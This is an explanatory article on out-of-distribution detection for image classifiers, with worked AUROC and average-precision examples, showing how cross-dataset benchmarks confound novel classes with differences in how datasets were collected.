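# How out-of-distribution benchmarks built from different datasets confuse novel classes with differences in data collection

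## How is an out-of-distribution test built from two datasets?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, which it learns from labelled examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing when a picture falls outside what the classifier learned. It is needed because an ordinary classifier has no option for "none of these". A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign one of those ten to a photograph of a house number, sometimes with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average probability of 91% for the predicted digit. They worried, for example, that a medical model could give a confident diagnosis when it should have called in a doctor.

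In-distribution (ID) data come from the same classes and source as the classifier's training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are images that a benchmark labels as different from the training data and that a detector should flag. Testing a detector requires both, and they usually come from a cross-dataset benchmark, which takes known classes from one published dataset and novel classes from another.

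### From class probabilities to a flag

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ for image $x$. If three classes have logits of 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and their probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Flatter logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give probabilities of 0.402, 0.329 and 0.269. Both sets add up to one because the formula divides by the sum of the exponentials, so no probability is left for a class outside the list.

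A detector adds a score, one number for each image, and a threshold on that score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the highest of the class probabilities. In the example, the MSP is 0.936 for one image and 0.402 for the other, so a detector with its threshold at 0.5 accepts the image with the peaked logits and flags the one with the flat logits. For this to work, the MSP only has to be lower, on the whole, for novel images than for known ones, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it tends to be. It doesn't have to be trustworthy as a probability, and the 91% on noise suggests that it isn't. MSP has remained the baseline for later detectors.

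The threshold depends on how many false alarms one will tolerate. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) sets it so that 95% of ID images pass, then reports the share of OOD images that also pass, called FPR95. Papers differ on which group counts as positive, though. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD images as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. Below, a higher score always means "more OOD", so the MSP-based score is 1 − MSP.

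### AUROC and average precision on six images

Most papers grade a detector's whole ranking of the test images, because a single threshold gives a narrow view of the detector. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize frogs, ships, cats and trucks, and the test set contains one picture of each plus two pictures of house numbers. The values in this example are invented.

| Image | Group | MSP | Score (1 − MSP) |
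|---|---|---|---|
| House number 7 | OOD | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Frog | ID | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| House number 3 | OOD | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ship | ID | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Cat | ID | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Truck | ID | 0.95 | 0.05 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of ID images wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD image ranks as more OOD than a random ID image. There are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The 7 outranks all four ID images, and the 3 outranks all of them except the frog. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 87.5%.

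Average precision (AP) comes from walking down the ranking. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are OOD. Recall is the share of all OOD images that the detector has flagged so far. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, give the sum over thresholds $k$ as

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k \text{precision}_k\,(\text{recall}_k - \text{recall}_{k-1})$$

At a threshold of 0.60 the detector flags only the 7, with precision 1 and recall ½. Lowering the threshold to the frog's score adds no recall, so that step adds nothing to the AP. Lowering it to the 3's score brings the flagged images to three, two of them OOD, so precision is ⅔ and recall rises by the remaining ½. The AP is 1 × ½ + ⅔ × ½, or 83.3%.

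Now take a useless detector that gives all six images the same score. Every pair is a tie, a tie counts half, and the AUROC is 50%. For AP there is only one step: the detector flags everything, at a precision of 2/6, while recall jumps from 0 to 1. Its AP is 33.3%, exactly the share of OOD images in the set. (A random order gives the same chance levels in a large test set. With only six images its AP averages about 53%, because one lucky hit at the top counts for so much.)

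If the test set instead contains ten copies of each ID image, it has 40 ID images and the same two house numbers. The useless detector still has an AUROC of 50%, but its AP falls to 2/42, or 4.8%. The MSP detector still orders seven of every eight pairs correctly, so its AUROC stays at 87.5%. Its AP drops to 58.3% because ten copies of the frog now rank between the 7 and the 3.

Hendrycks and Gimpel print the chance level next to each result for this reason. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP approximates. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on pictures of scenes, that area was 97%, with a chance level of 67%. For a classifier of news stories tested on two subjects withheld from training, it was 56%, which would look like a failure without the chance level of 4.5%. The AUROCs were similar, at 95% and 92%. Ahmed and Courville do not use AUROC, arguing that novel inputs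 are rare in practice and that AUROC does not depend on how rare they are.

### The recipe on small photographs

CIFAR-10 is a set of colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A cross-dataset benchmark built on it goes like this:

1. Train a classifier on the 50,000 training images.
2. Keep the 10,000 test images as the ID part of the test.
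3. Pick another published dataset with a different list of classes, such as SVHN (house numbers), LSUN (scenes) or TinyImageNet (200 classes, mostly objects and animals). Crop or shrink its images to 32 × 32 where they are larger.
4. Run both sets through the classifier and compute a score for every image.
5. Count every CIFAR-10 image as ID and every image from the other dataset as OOD, and compute the AUROC, AP or FPR95.

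Nobody has to look at single images in step 5. The dataset that an image comes from is its label.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and this way of testing it. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier using two kinds of outliers: images from SUN, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene, and synthetic noise. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits on handwritten characters, typeface characters and black-and-white CIFAR-10 images.

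Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced LSUN and TinyImageNet as out-of-distribution test sets in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They made two versions of each, one by cropping random patches of 32 × 32 pixels and one by shrinking the whole picture. They also added iSUN, a set of 8,925 scene photographs, which they shrank too. With one of their CIFAR-10 networks, MSP reached AUROCs between 94.1% and 95.4% on these five sets. Their own detector, ODIN, which rescales the logits before the softmax and alters each input slightly to raise its top probability, reached 98.2% to 99.2%.

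SVHN was also used as a training set at this time. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) uses LSUN as the outlier set for both an SVHN classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the baseline detected 46.3% of the LSUN images with the SVHN classifier but only 14.0% with the CIFAR-10 classifier, so the difficulty of an outlier set depends a good deal on the classifier's training data. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) also trains on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. By 2019, Ahmed and Courville were describing LSUN, SVHN and TinyImageNet as typical outlier sets for CIFAR-10. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, still used SVHN, iSUN and both versions of LSUN, along with Textures and Places365.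 Their MSP baseline scored between 90.8% and 95.5% on the six sets.

### The ImageNet version and the current suite

Huang and Li built the same kind of test with ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, because they doubted that solutions for small datasets would transfer. When they raised the number of known ImageNet classes from 50 to 1,000, the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.3% to 76.9%.

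The benchmark has four outlier sets. One comes from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and contains 10,000 random images from 110 plant classes absent from ImageNet-1K. Two more come from the scene collections SUN and Places, and each contains 10,000 random images from 50 categories, including forest and iceberg. The fourth is the entire Textures dataset, which has 5,640 pictures of surface patterns. MSP had an AUROC of 87.6% on the iNaturalist images and 74.5% on Textures.

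Researchers paired datasets in many different ways, which made results from different groups hard to compare. OpenOOD is a shared code base that fixes the pairs and the testing procedure. Its original paper, *OpenOOD* (2022), describes building tests from two datasets as common practice. Version 1.5, from Zhang and colleagues, sorts the outlier datasets into near-OOD (hard) and far-OOD (easy).

| Classifier trained on | Earlier outlier sets | OpenOOD v1.5, near-OOD | OpenOOD v1.5, far-OOD |
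|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN, LSUN, iSUN, TinyImageNet, SVHN | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The suite has two more benchmarks, for CIFAR-100 and for a 200-class subset of ImageNet. SSB-hard consists of 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, and NINCO consists of 5,879 hand-picked images. For CIFAR-10, the split between near-OOD and far-OOD is based on image content. That is hard to judge with 1,000 known classes, so for ImageNet-1K Zhang and colleagues based the split on how well existing detectors did on each set. MSP scores 88.0% on near-OOD and 90.7% on far-OOD for CIFAR-10, and 76.0% and 85.2% for ImageNet-1K. Some of the OOD sets share a source with the ID data, since CIFAR-100 comes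 from the same larger image collection as CIFAR-10, and SSB-hard from the same one as ImageNet-1K.

In 2026 OpenOOD is the usual reference, though some papers still use the older sets. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adopt its near and far groups. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, call Huang and Li's four sets the traditional protocol but use OpenOOD version 1.5. *DAVIS* (2026) also follows OpenOOD, but keeps SUN and Places for ImageNet, and iSUN and both versions of LSUN for CIFAR.

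### Why the recipe spread

The appeal was mostly practical. Earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often had poor or proprietary data, according to the *Unified Survey*, and reusing published datasets made evaluation easier. Researchers can download a new outlier set and use it without further annotation, because the dataset's class list determines what is novel. When two datasets have very different subjects, their classes are almost always disjoint. For example, SVHN's classes are all digits, and CIFAR-10 has no digit classes.

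A set labelled as novel can be contaminated with images of known classes, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) points out that this risk grows as the novel classes get closer to the known ones. Ahmed and Courville noticed that TinyImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because of such overlaps. Wang and colleagues list Places365 among the sets whose classes exclude those of CIFAR-10. Both can be right, because a photograph labelled "harbour" may well contain a ship, which is a CIFAR-10 class. Some newer sets use more human labour to deal with this problem. *In or Out?* (2023) reports that human labellers judged the photographs for OpenImage-O, and 17,632 were included as OOD.

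### What can differ between two datasets

The literature divides the differences between training and test data into two kinds. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write $P_{tr}$ for the training distribution, $P_{te}$ for the test distribution, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its class. Semantic shift is a change in what the images show, here the appearance of classes absent from training. If $Y_{tr}$ and $Y_{te}$ are the sets of classes in training and test, then

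$$Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset, \quad\text{so that}\quad P_{tr}(y) = 0 \ \text{ for all } y \in Y_{te}$$

House numbers in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier fit this definition. Covariate shift is a change in how the images look while the class stays the same:

$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x), \qquad P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x)$$

Photographing the same ten classes with a new camera is an example of covariate shift. The images change, but a given image still has the label it would have had before. The inequality alone does not distinguish the two kinds of shift, because new classes also change which images appear. The difference is that under covariate shift, all the examples still come from the training classes.

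Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$ while $P(x)$ stays fixed. This definition is hard to apply to a novel class, which also changes $P(x)$, since pictures of house numbers, for example, hardly ever occur in CIFAR-10. The definition in *ImageNet-OOD* is easier to apply. When a test is built from two datasets, semantic and covariate shift usually occur together, as Wang and colleagues note for Places images given to an ImageNet classifier.

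Much covariate shift goes back to the acquisition pipeline, meaning all the steps from choosing what to record to the stored file:

- Selection is the choice of what goes into the dataset. The makers of OpenImage-O chose its pictures one by one from photographs that came from Flickr, as *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes, so each had first to be something a person wanted to upload.
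- Capture covers the camera or scanner, the lighting and the preparation of the subject. The medical suite *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) includes 503 microscope slides of tissue with one standard stain. Another stain would show the same tissue in other colours.
- Registration means moving, rotating or warping images so that they line up with a common frame or template. Software may turn and stretch a brain scan, for instance, until the brain sits where a reference brain sits.
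- Resizing brings images to a set number of pixels. The iNaturalist images that Huang and Li used measure at most 800 pixels on the longer side, while those from Places have at least 512 on the shorter, and at test time both go to 480 × 480.
- Compression makes the file smaller, often at the cost of fine detail. A photograph saved as a low-quality JPEG shows faint square blocks that are absent from the same photograph in a lossless format.

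## Why can a high score fail to show that novel classes were detected?

Suppose a detector attached to a CIFAR-10 classifier ranks nearly all of SVHN's house numbers as more OOD than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. It may be responding to the subject of the pictures, or to their framing, sharpness or colour balance, which could differ even if both datasets showed the same things. The AUROC would be the same either way. In 2019, Ahmed and Courville warned that the field might only be getting better at telling apart the quirks that each dataset gets from its collection and curation.

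### Two of the four cells are empty

Here, a source means a dataset together with its acquisition pipeline. An image's class can be known or novel, and the image can come from source A, which supplied the training data, or from another source, B, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Source A (here CIFAR-10) | Source B (here SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | CIFAR-10 test images, counted as ID | Frogs, ships and trucks recorded the way SVHN was: empty |
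| **Novel class** | House numbers recorded the way CIFAR-10 was: empty | SVHN images, counted as OOD |

A cross-dataset benchmark takes every known-class image from dataset A and every novel-class image from dataset B. Novelty and source are therefore perfectly correlated, which confounds them as possible causes of a high score. Separating their effects requires images of known classes from B or novel classes from A. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticizes how existing benchmarks treat the first group, since they either leave out known classes with a changed appearance or count them as OOD.

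More images from the same two cells don't separate the effect of novelty from the effect of the source. Suppose novelty raises a detector's average score by $s$ and the move to source B raises it by $n$. If the two effects simply add, the gap between the filled cells is $s + n$. A million images in each cell would give a very precise estimate of that sum, but not of $s$ or $n$ separately. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) makes the same point about training data. Any single distribution has one fixed relation between the label and the rest of the image, so discovering that the relation is spurious requires another distribution. Adding outlier datasets from further sources doesn't solve the problem either, because each dataset adds two unknowns but only one new sum.

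Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, write the problem down for driving video. They wanted to rank clips by whether a person ought to review them. Let $y(c)$ be 1 if clip $c$ deserves review and 0 if it doesn't, and let $d(c)$ be the dataset that the clip comes from. The routine clips come from a dataset called nuScenes. If all the review-worthy clips come from two others, Waymo and BDD100K, then

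$$y(c) = \mathbf{1}\,[\,d(c) \in \{\text{Waymo}, \text{BDD}\}\,]$$

and any score that separates the datasets gets a high AP for $y$, whether or not it has anything to do with what happens on the road.

Their own benchmark is slightly less extreme, because 10 of its 32 review-worthy clips come from nuScenes, as do all 32 routine ones. But a detector could still score well by recognizing only the source. If it ranked the 22 outside clips first and the 42 nuScenes clips after them in random order, its AP would be about 90% on average, compared with 89% for their trained detector.

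### Why the best separator may ignore content

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, give a more general form of the argument. They study collections of web photographs rather than OOD benchmarks, but their model carries over. They treat an image as a pair $(S, N)$, where $S$ is the semantic content and $N$ is the nuisance component, which takes in resolution, compression and colour statistics. If $p_i(S, N)$ is the probability of that pair in dataset $i$, the best possible guess at an image's dataset is the $i$ for which $p_i(S, N)$ is largest. With two datasets this comes down to a ratio, which splits into two factors:

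$$\frac{p_B(S,N)}{p_A(S,N)} = \frac{p_B(S)}{p_A(S)} \times \frac{p_B(N \mid S)}{p_A(N \mid S)}$$

A test of content alone would use only the first factor. In Saleknia and Sabokrou's terms, it would sum over all values of $N$ and compare what remains. Nobody can do this exactly, because the data has no labels for $N$.

Suppose that every image in B bears some trace of processing that no image in A has. A rule that uses only $N$ then sorts all the test images correctly, and so does a rule that uses only $S$, since the two datasets have no classes in common. Both rules reach an AUROC of 100% and give the same answer for every image in the benchmark. Their answers would differ for every image in the two empty cells. The content rule would flag a house number from source A and accept a truck from source B, and the nuisance rule would do the opposite.

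When the traces are less clear-cut, the best separator uses both kinds of evidence, but it can still rely mostly on $N$. $N$ may be much easier to use, because a trace of resizing is visible in a small patch of pixels, while recognizing a truck takes most of the picture. Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks, trained to name an image's dataset, still tended to predict particular datasets according to resolution, even for textures with no content.

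An OOD detector can separate source A from source B without learning the traces of B. In the usual setup, its classifier trains on A alone, but the detector only has to give a higher score to images that lack the usual traces of A. A detector can therefore score well on the test this way, though this leaves open whether a given detector does so.

Some detectors are also tuned using data from the outlier set. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the original ODIN chooses the size of its input changes from 21 candidates, using a validation set that is half ID and half OOD, and repeats the choice for each outlier dataset. This procedure picks the setting that best separates the two datasets, even if the separation comes from differences in how they were collected. Even without such tuning, researchers make the same kind of choice over time when they keep the detectors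 that do well on a benchmark.

### Two invented detectors

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the ranking of detectors can go wrong. Suppose scores in each cell follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and known/A has a mean of 0. Novelty moves the mean by $s$, source B moves it by $n$, and the two effects add. Detector 1 reacts mostly to novelty, with $s = 1.0$ and $n = 0.3$. Detector 2 reacts mostly to the source, with $s = 0.3$ and $n = 2.0$.

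Since AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, what matters is the difference between two random scores, one from each group. That difference is itself normal, with a mean equal to the gap between the groups and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Hence

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Detector 1 on the cross-dataset test, the gap is 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3. Dividing by √2 gives 0.92, and $\Phi(0.92)$ is 82%. The other values follow in the same way.

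| Groups compared | Detector 1: gap | Detector 1: AUROC | Detector 2: gap | Detector 2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel/B above known/A (cross-dataset) | 1.3 | 82% | 2.3 | 95% |
| Novel/A above known/A (same source) | 1.0 | 76% | 0.3 | 58% |
| Known/B above known/A (source only) | 0.3 | 58% | 2.0 | 92% |
| Novel/A above known/B | 0.7 | 69% | −1.7 | 11% |

Detector 2 wins the cross-dataset test by 13 points but loses the same-source test by 18. The order reverses because the cross-dataset result depends only on the sum $s + n$, so a detector gains as much from reacting to the source ($n$) as from reacting to novelty ($s$). When the source is held fixed, $n$ drops out and Detector 2 has only its $s$ of 0.3.

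The worst result is in the last row of the table. When a novel image from the familiar source is paired with a known image from the new source, Detector 2 ranks the two in the wrong order 89% of the time.

The same problem shows up as false alarms. With each detector's threshold set at 1.645, so that 95% of known/A images pass, Detector 2 flags 64% of known-class images from source B but only 9% of novel-class images from source A. Detector 1 flags 9% of the known-class images from B and 26% of the novel-class images from A. Detector 1 is also weak, but its alarms have more to do with novel classes.

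The cross-dataset AUROC can be 95% even if $s$ is negative. A detector with $s = -0.5$ and $n = 2.8$ also has a gap of 2.3, but its AUROC on a same-source test would be 36%, so it would rank novel images as less OOD than known ones more often than not.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real detectors don't follow these rules exactly. Hsu and colleagues ran an experiment that allows a check, using DomainNet, a dataset of photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture of the same 345 classes. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes, then tested detectors on photographs of the other 172, on sketches of the known classes and on sketches of the unseen ones. They compared MSP with several detectors, including their own DeConf-C\*, which scores an image by how closely its features point in the direction of the nearest class.

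| Test images, against photographs of known classes | MSP: AUROC | DeConf-C\*: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, unseen classes | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| Sketches, known classes | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches, unseen classes | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| Last row as it would be if the effects added | 91% | 94% |

The ranking of the two detectors reverses here as well. The bottom row is the result of converting the first two AUROCs to gaps with the formula above, adding the gaps and converting the sum back to an AUROC. Both detectors fall well short of it, so the effects were less than additive in this case. A plausible reason for MSP is that its score depends on the highest of 173 probabilities, which can't fall below 1/173. If a sketch has already lowered that probability, novelty has less room to lower it further.

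When the new source was a set of quick line drawings, DeConf-C\* had an AUROC of 96.9% for known classes and 97.4% for unseen ones. A reader who saw only the 97.4% could not tell that known classes scored almost as high. A third detector, based on distances between features, scored slightly lower on unseen classes (66.1%) than on known ones (67.4%).

If the effects of novelty and source don't add, a same-source test on A no longer predicts how well the detector picks out novel classes within source B, so someone has to measure that directly. The confound also gets worse, because the gap between the two filled cells now contains a third unknown, the interaction between novelty and source. Such interactions may be common. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a study of 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, concludes that a test's difficulty depends on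 what the model attends to and how this interacts with the method, and that overall similarity to the training data doesn't determine it.

Unequal variances change the formula to

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two groups. A wider spread brings the AUROC closer to 50%, but it can also conceal a problem. Suppose source B leaves the mean score of known classes at 0 and doubles the standard deviation. The AUROC for known/B against known/A is then exactly 50%, which looks like perfect indifference to the source. At the threshold of 1.645, though, the share of known-class images flagged rises from 5% to 21%. It is therefore worth reporting false alarms on known/B alongside the AUROC.

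### When the source hides novelty

So far $n$ has been positive, meaning that a new source makes images look more OOD, but it can also be negative. A detector with $s = 1.0$ and $n = -1.5$ has a same-source AUROC of 76%, like Detector 1, but a cross-dataset AUROC of only 36%. A low cross-dataset score therefore does not prove that a detector misses novel classes.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow computes how probable an image is under the distribution it has learned. It assigned higher probability to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images. SVHN averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 test images 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher probability. Two other families of generative model behaved the same way, but a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher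 probability to CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the means and variances of the pixel data and the curvature of the model. Their explanation does not directly involve what the pictures show.

Ahmed and Courville saw something similar with patches cropped from LSUN's scene photographs. They modelled the colours of CIFAR-10's pixels with a mixture of three normal distributions and flagged images with improbable colours. The AP was at least 96.8% on four other outlier sets but only 58.1% on these crops. Most of the crops are nearly uniform in colour and texture, so their pixel values fall well inside the range that CIFAR-10 covers. When they flagged images with weak edges instead, the same uniformity made the crops easier to detect, and the AP rose to about 87.5%.

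SVHN's images of house numbers may be smoother than CIFAR-10's images of animals because of what they show or because of how the images were cropped and shrunk. Comparing the two datasets cannot show how much each contributes. This confound makes it hard to explain a detector's failures as well as its successes.

### Contamination and difficulty

Two other problems can distort the same scores and need different remedies. One is contamination, in which the benchmark counts known-class images, such as TinyImageNet's dogs, as novel/B when they belong in known/B.

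With the invented detectors, including known classes among the supposedly novel images lowers the score of Detector 1, the better novelty detector, more than that of Detector 2. If one in ten of these images is a known class from source B, Detector 1 drops from 82.1% to 79.7%, because it correctly gives most of the known-class images low scores. Detector 2 drops only from 94.8% to 94.5%, because it flags them along with everything else from source B.

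Removing the mislabelled images restores the original figures of 82% and 95%, with Detector 2 still ahead, so cleaning the labels does not remove the confound. Yang and colleagues addressed both problems when they built ImageNet-OOD. They took the novel classes from ImageNet-21K to avoid needless covariate shift, and chose them by hand to leave out ambiguous ones.

Difficulty depends on how different the novel classes are from the known ones, and it varies a great deal even within one dataset. Ahmed and Courville left each CIFAR-10 class out of training in turn and used it as the novel class. The AP of MSP ranged from 14.1% for automobiles to 49.1% for deer, against a chance level of 10%. Automobiles are probably hard because trucks remain among the known classes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) grades test images by how far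 their content and appearance depart from the ID data. Most detectors did much better on images whose content differed more, and some also flagged images whose appearance had changed a lot.

Familiar surroundings can make a novel object look familiar too. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) separates OOD inputs that share environmental features with the training data from inputs that don't, and finds the first kind hard to detect with common methods. Using a single source doesn't remove the link between objects and their surroundings. Ahmed and Courville mention that most photos of ringneck snakes, which are small, show them in somebody's hand. If that species is the novel class, a detector could flag it because of the hand.

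A drop in AUROC between two benchmarks may also reflect a difference in how hard their novel classes are to detect. Suppose a detector has a cross-dataset AUROC of 95% on house numbers and a same-source AUROC of 58% on a held-out animal. Detector 2 would produce these results, but so would a detector whose score doesn't depend on the source ($n = 0$), if house numbers raised its score by 2.3 and the animal by only 0.3. The known/B cell distinguishes the two, since Detector 2 has an AUROC of 92% there and the other detector 50%. Using the same novel classes in both sources, as Hsu and colleagues did with their photographs and sketches, also helps because the classes then can't account for the drop.

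## Is it a mistake for a detector to react to a different camera?

Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. Their classifier still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence. ViM, a detector that combines a classifier's internal features with its logits, scored the original photograph as less OOD than 99% of the novel images in ImageNet-OOD, but scored the zoomed version as less OOD than only 61.6% of them. A photographer with a longer lens could have taken the zoomed picture, so a new camera might change ViM's score in a similar way.

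Whether reacting to a different camera is a mistake depends on whether the detector's alarm is meant to indicate a new class, a classification error, or an image unlike the training data.

### Flagging new classes

Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should react only to semantic changes, such as a new kind of object, and not to changes of camera or compression. In their examples, somebody would act on the novelty. A tool that identifies species from naturalists' photographs should refer an unknown species to an expert, and a diagnostic tool should flag a novel disease instead of assigning it to a known subtype. Experts would waste a lot of time if the first tool also sent them photographs just because a naturalist had a new phone.

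Which factors are semantic depends on the task. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should recognize the bed. Ahmed and Courville write that wanting the object classifier to be less certain because of the odd setting means preferring a biased model. By the same reasoning, the camera is irrelevant to identifying species, though it would be semantic if the task were to identify cameras.

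*COOkeD* (2025) adopts this goal too, and treats known classes with a changed appearance as ID because the classifier should be able to classify them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that using a classifier's predictions to detect covariate shift works against the classifier's design, because designers choose network architectures and alter training images to keep those predictions the same under such shift.

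Classifiers often fail to recognize known classes in a new kind of picture, even though they should. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 300 object classes from five of DomainNet's six kinds of picture. Its accuracy was 69.4% on those kinds but only 14.5% on the sixth, quick line drawings. A perfect new-class detector would accept all of these drawings, since their classes are known, and the user would get a wrong answer for 85.5% of them. Calling for a better classifier doesn't help anyone who has to use the present one.

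### Flagging the classifier's mistakes

Many papers on OOD detection say that they want to catch a classifier's mistakes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that the benchmarks test something else. A benchmark compares detector scores with an outlier label, which records whether an image comes from a different distribution. The stated purpose requires a failure label:

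$$y_f = \mathbf{1}\,[\,y \neq \hat{y}(x)\,]$$

Here $y$ is the true class and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the classifier's prediction, so the label is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

They illustrate this with a classifier that tells apes from bears. People can disagree about whether an ape of an unfamiliar breed is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier called it a bear. The classifier always fails on a meerkat or a house number, because neither possible answer is right. It also fails when it calls an ordinary test image of a bear an ape, yet the usual benchmark labels that image an inlier and rewards a detector for accepting it.

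Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, call their version of this goal model-specific. They label an image $x$ with true class $y$ as +1 (accept) if the deployed classifier $f$ gives $f(x) = y$, and −1 (reject) otherwise. Two simpler policies are special cases of this rule. Rejecting every covariate-shifted image is right if the classifier is always correct on ID data and always wrong on shifted data, and accepting every such image is right if the classifier is always correct on both.

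Most classifiers do worse on an unfamiliar kind of picture but don't fail completely. When Long and colleagues used clipart as the unseen kind, the classifier got 61.7% of the images right, compared with 70.8% on the familiar kinds. Rejecting all the clipart would throw away those correct answers, while accepting all of it would let through the 38.3% that are wrong.

The choice of goal can also change which detector looks best. Jaeger and colleagues measure the error rate among the images a detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds. They compared MSP with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. For one classifier trained on CIFAR-100, MSP had the lower error rate on digitally corrupted images (6.9% against 8.3%), but the Mahalanobis detector had the lower rate when the novel classes came from TinyImageNet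 (22.2% against 25.5%). None of the published methods they tested beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of shifts.

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) objects that Averly and Chao's approach gives every model its own criteria for rejecting data, even on the same dataset. This seems to be exactly what a hospital running one classifier needs, but it is more awkward for a benchmark because the correct labels change with the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that alters the classifier could even improve its detection score by adding mistakes that are easy to catch, so they use a measure that also counts the classifier's errors.

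When a deployed model makes a prediction, nobody knows yet whether it is wrong. The detector has to infer this from other evidence, including an unfamiliar appearance.

### Flagging any departure from the training data

The best argument for the broadest goal is that a classifier's measured accuracy applies only to images like those in its test set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. If nobody has measured the model's accuracy at night, a warning is reasonable even if most of its predictions turn out to be right.

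*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* describes a classifier trained to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on photographs without ink marks. Its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink. The two classes hadn't changed, so a perfect detector of new classes would not have flagged the inked images.

A goal this broad needs a limit, however, because every new image differs from the training data in some way. Jaeger and colleagues ask how much variation should still count as the same distribution, which is partly a matter of judgement. There may also be a simpler way to handle a new camera. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect* notes that medical metadata can reveal a new device or site, whereas ink shows up only in the image. A clinic knows when it has bought a camera and can test the classifier on labelled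 images from it. If accuracy does not drop, further alarms about the camera have little value.

Existing detectors don't do this reliably either. In the skin-lesion study, the Mahalanobis detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black, although black ink also reduced accuracy. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes 202,000 images that researchers took with a real camera while varying the environment and sensor settings. Existing OOD detectors did not handle these shifts, and the researchers conclude that the field should revisit its definition of OOD.

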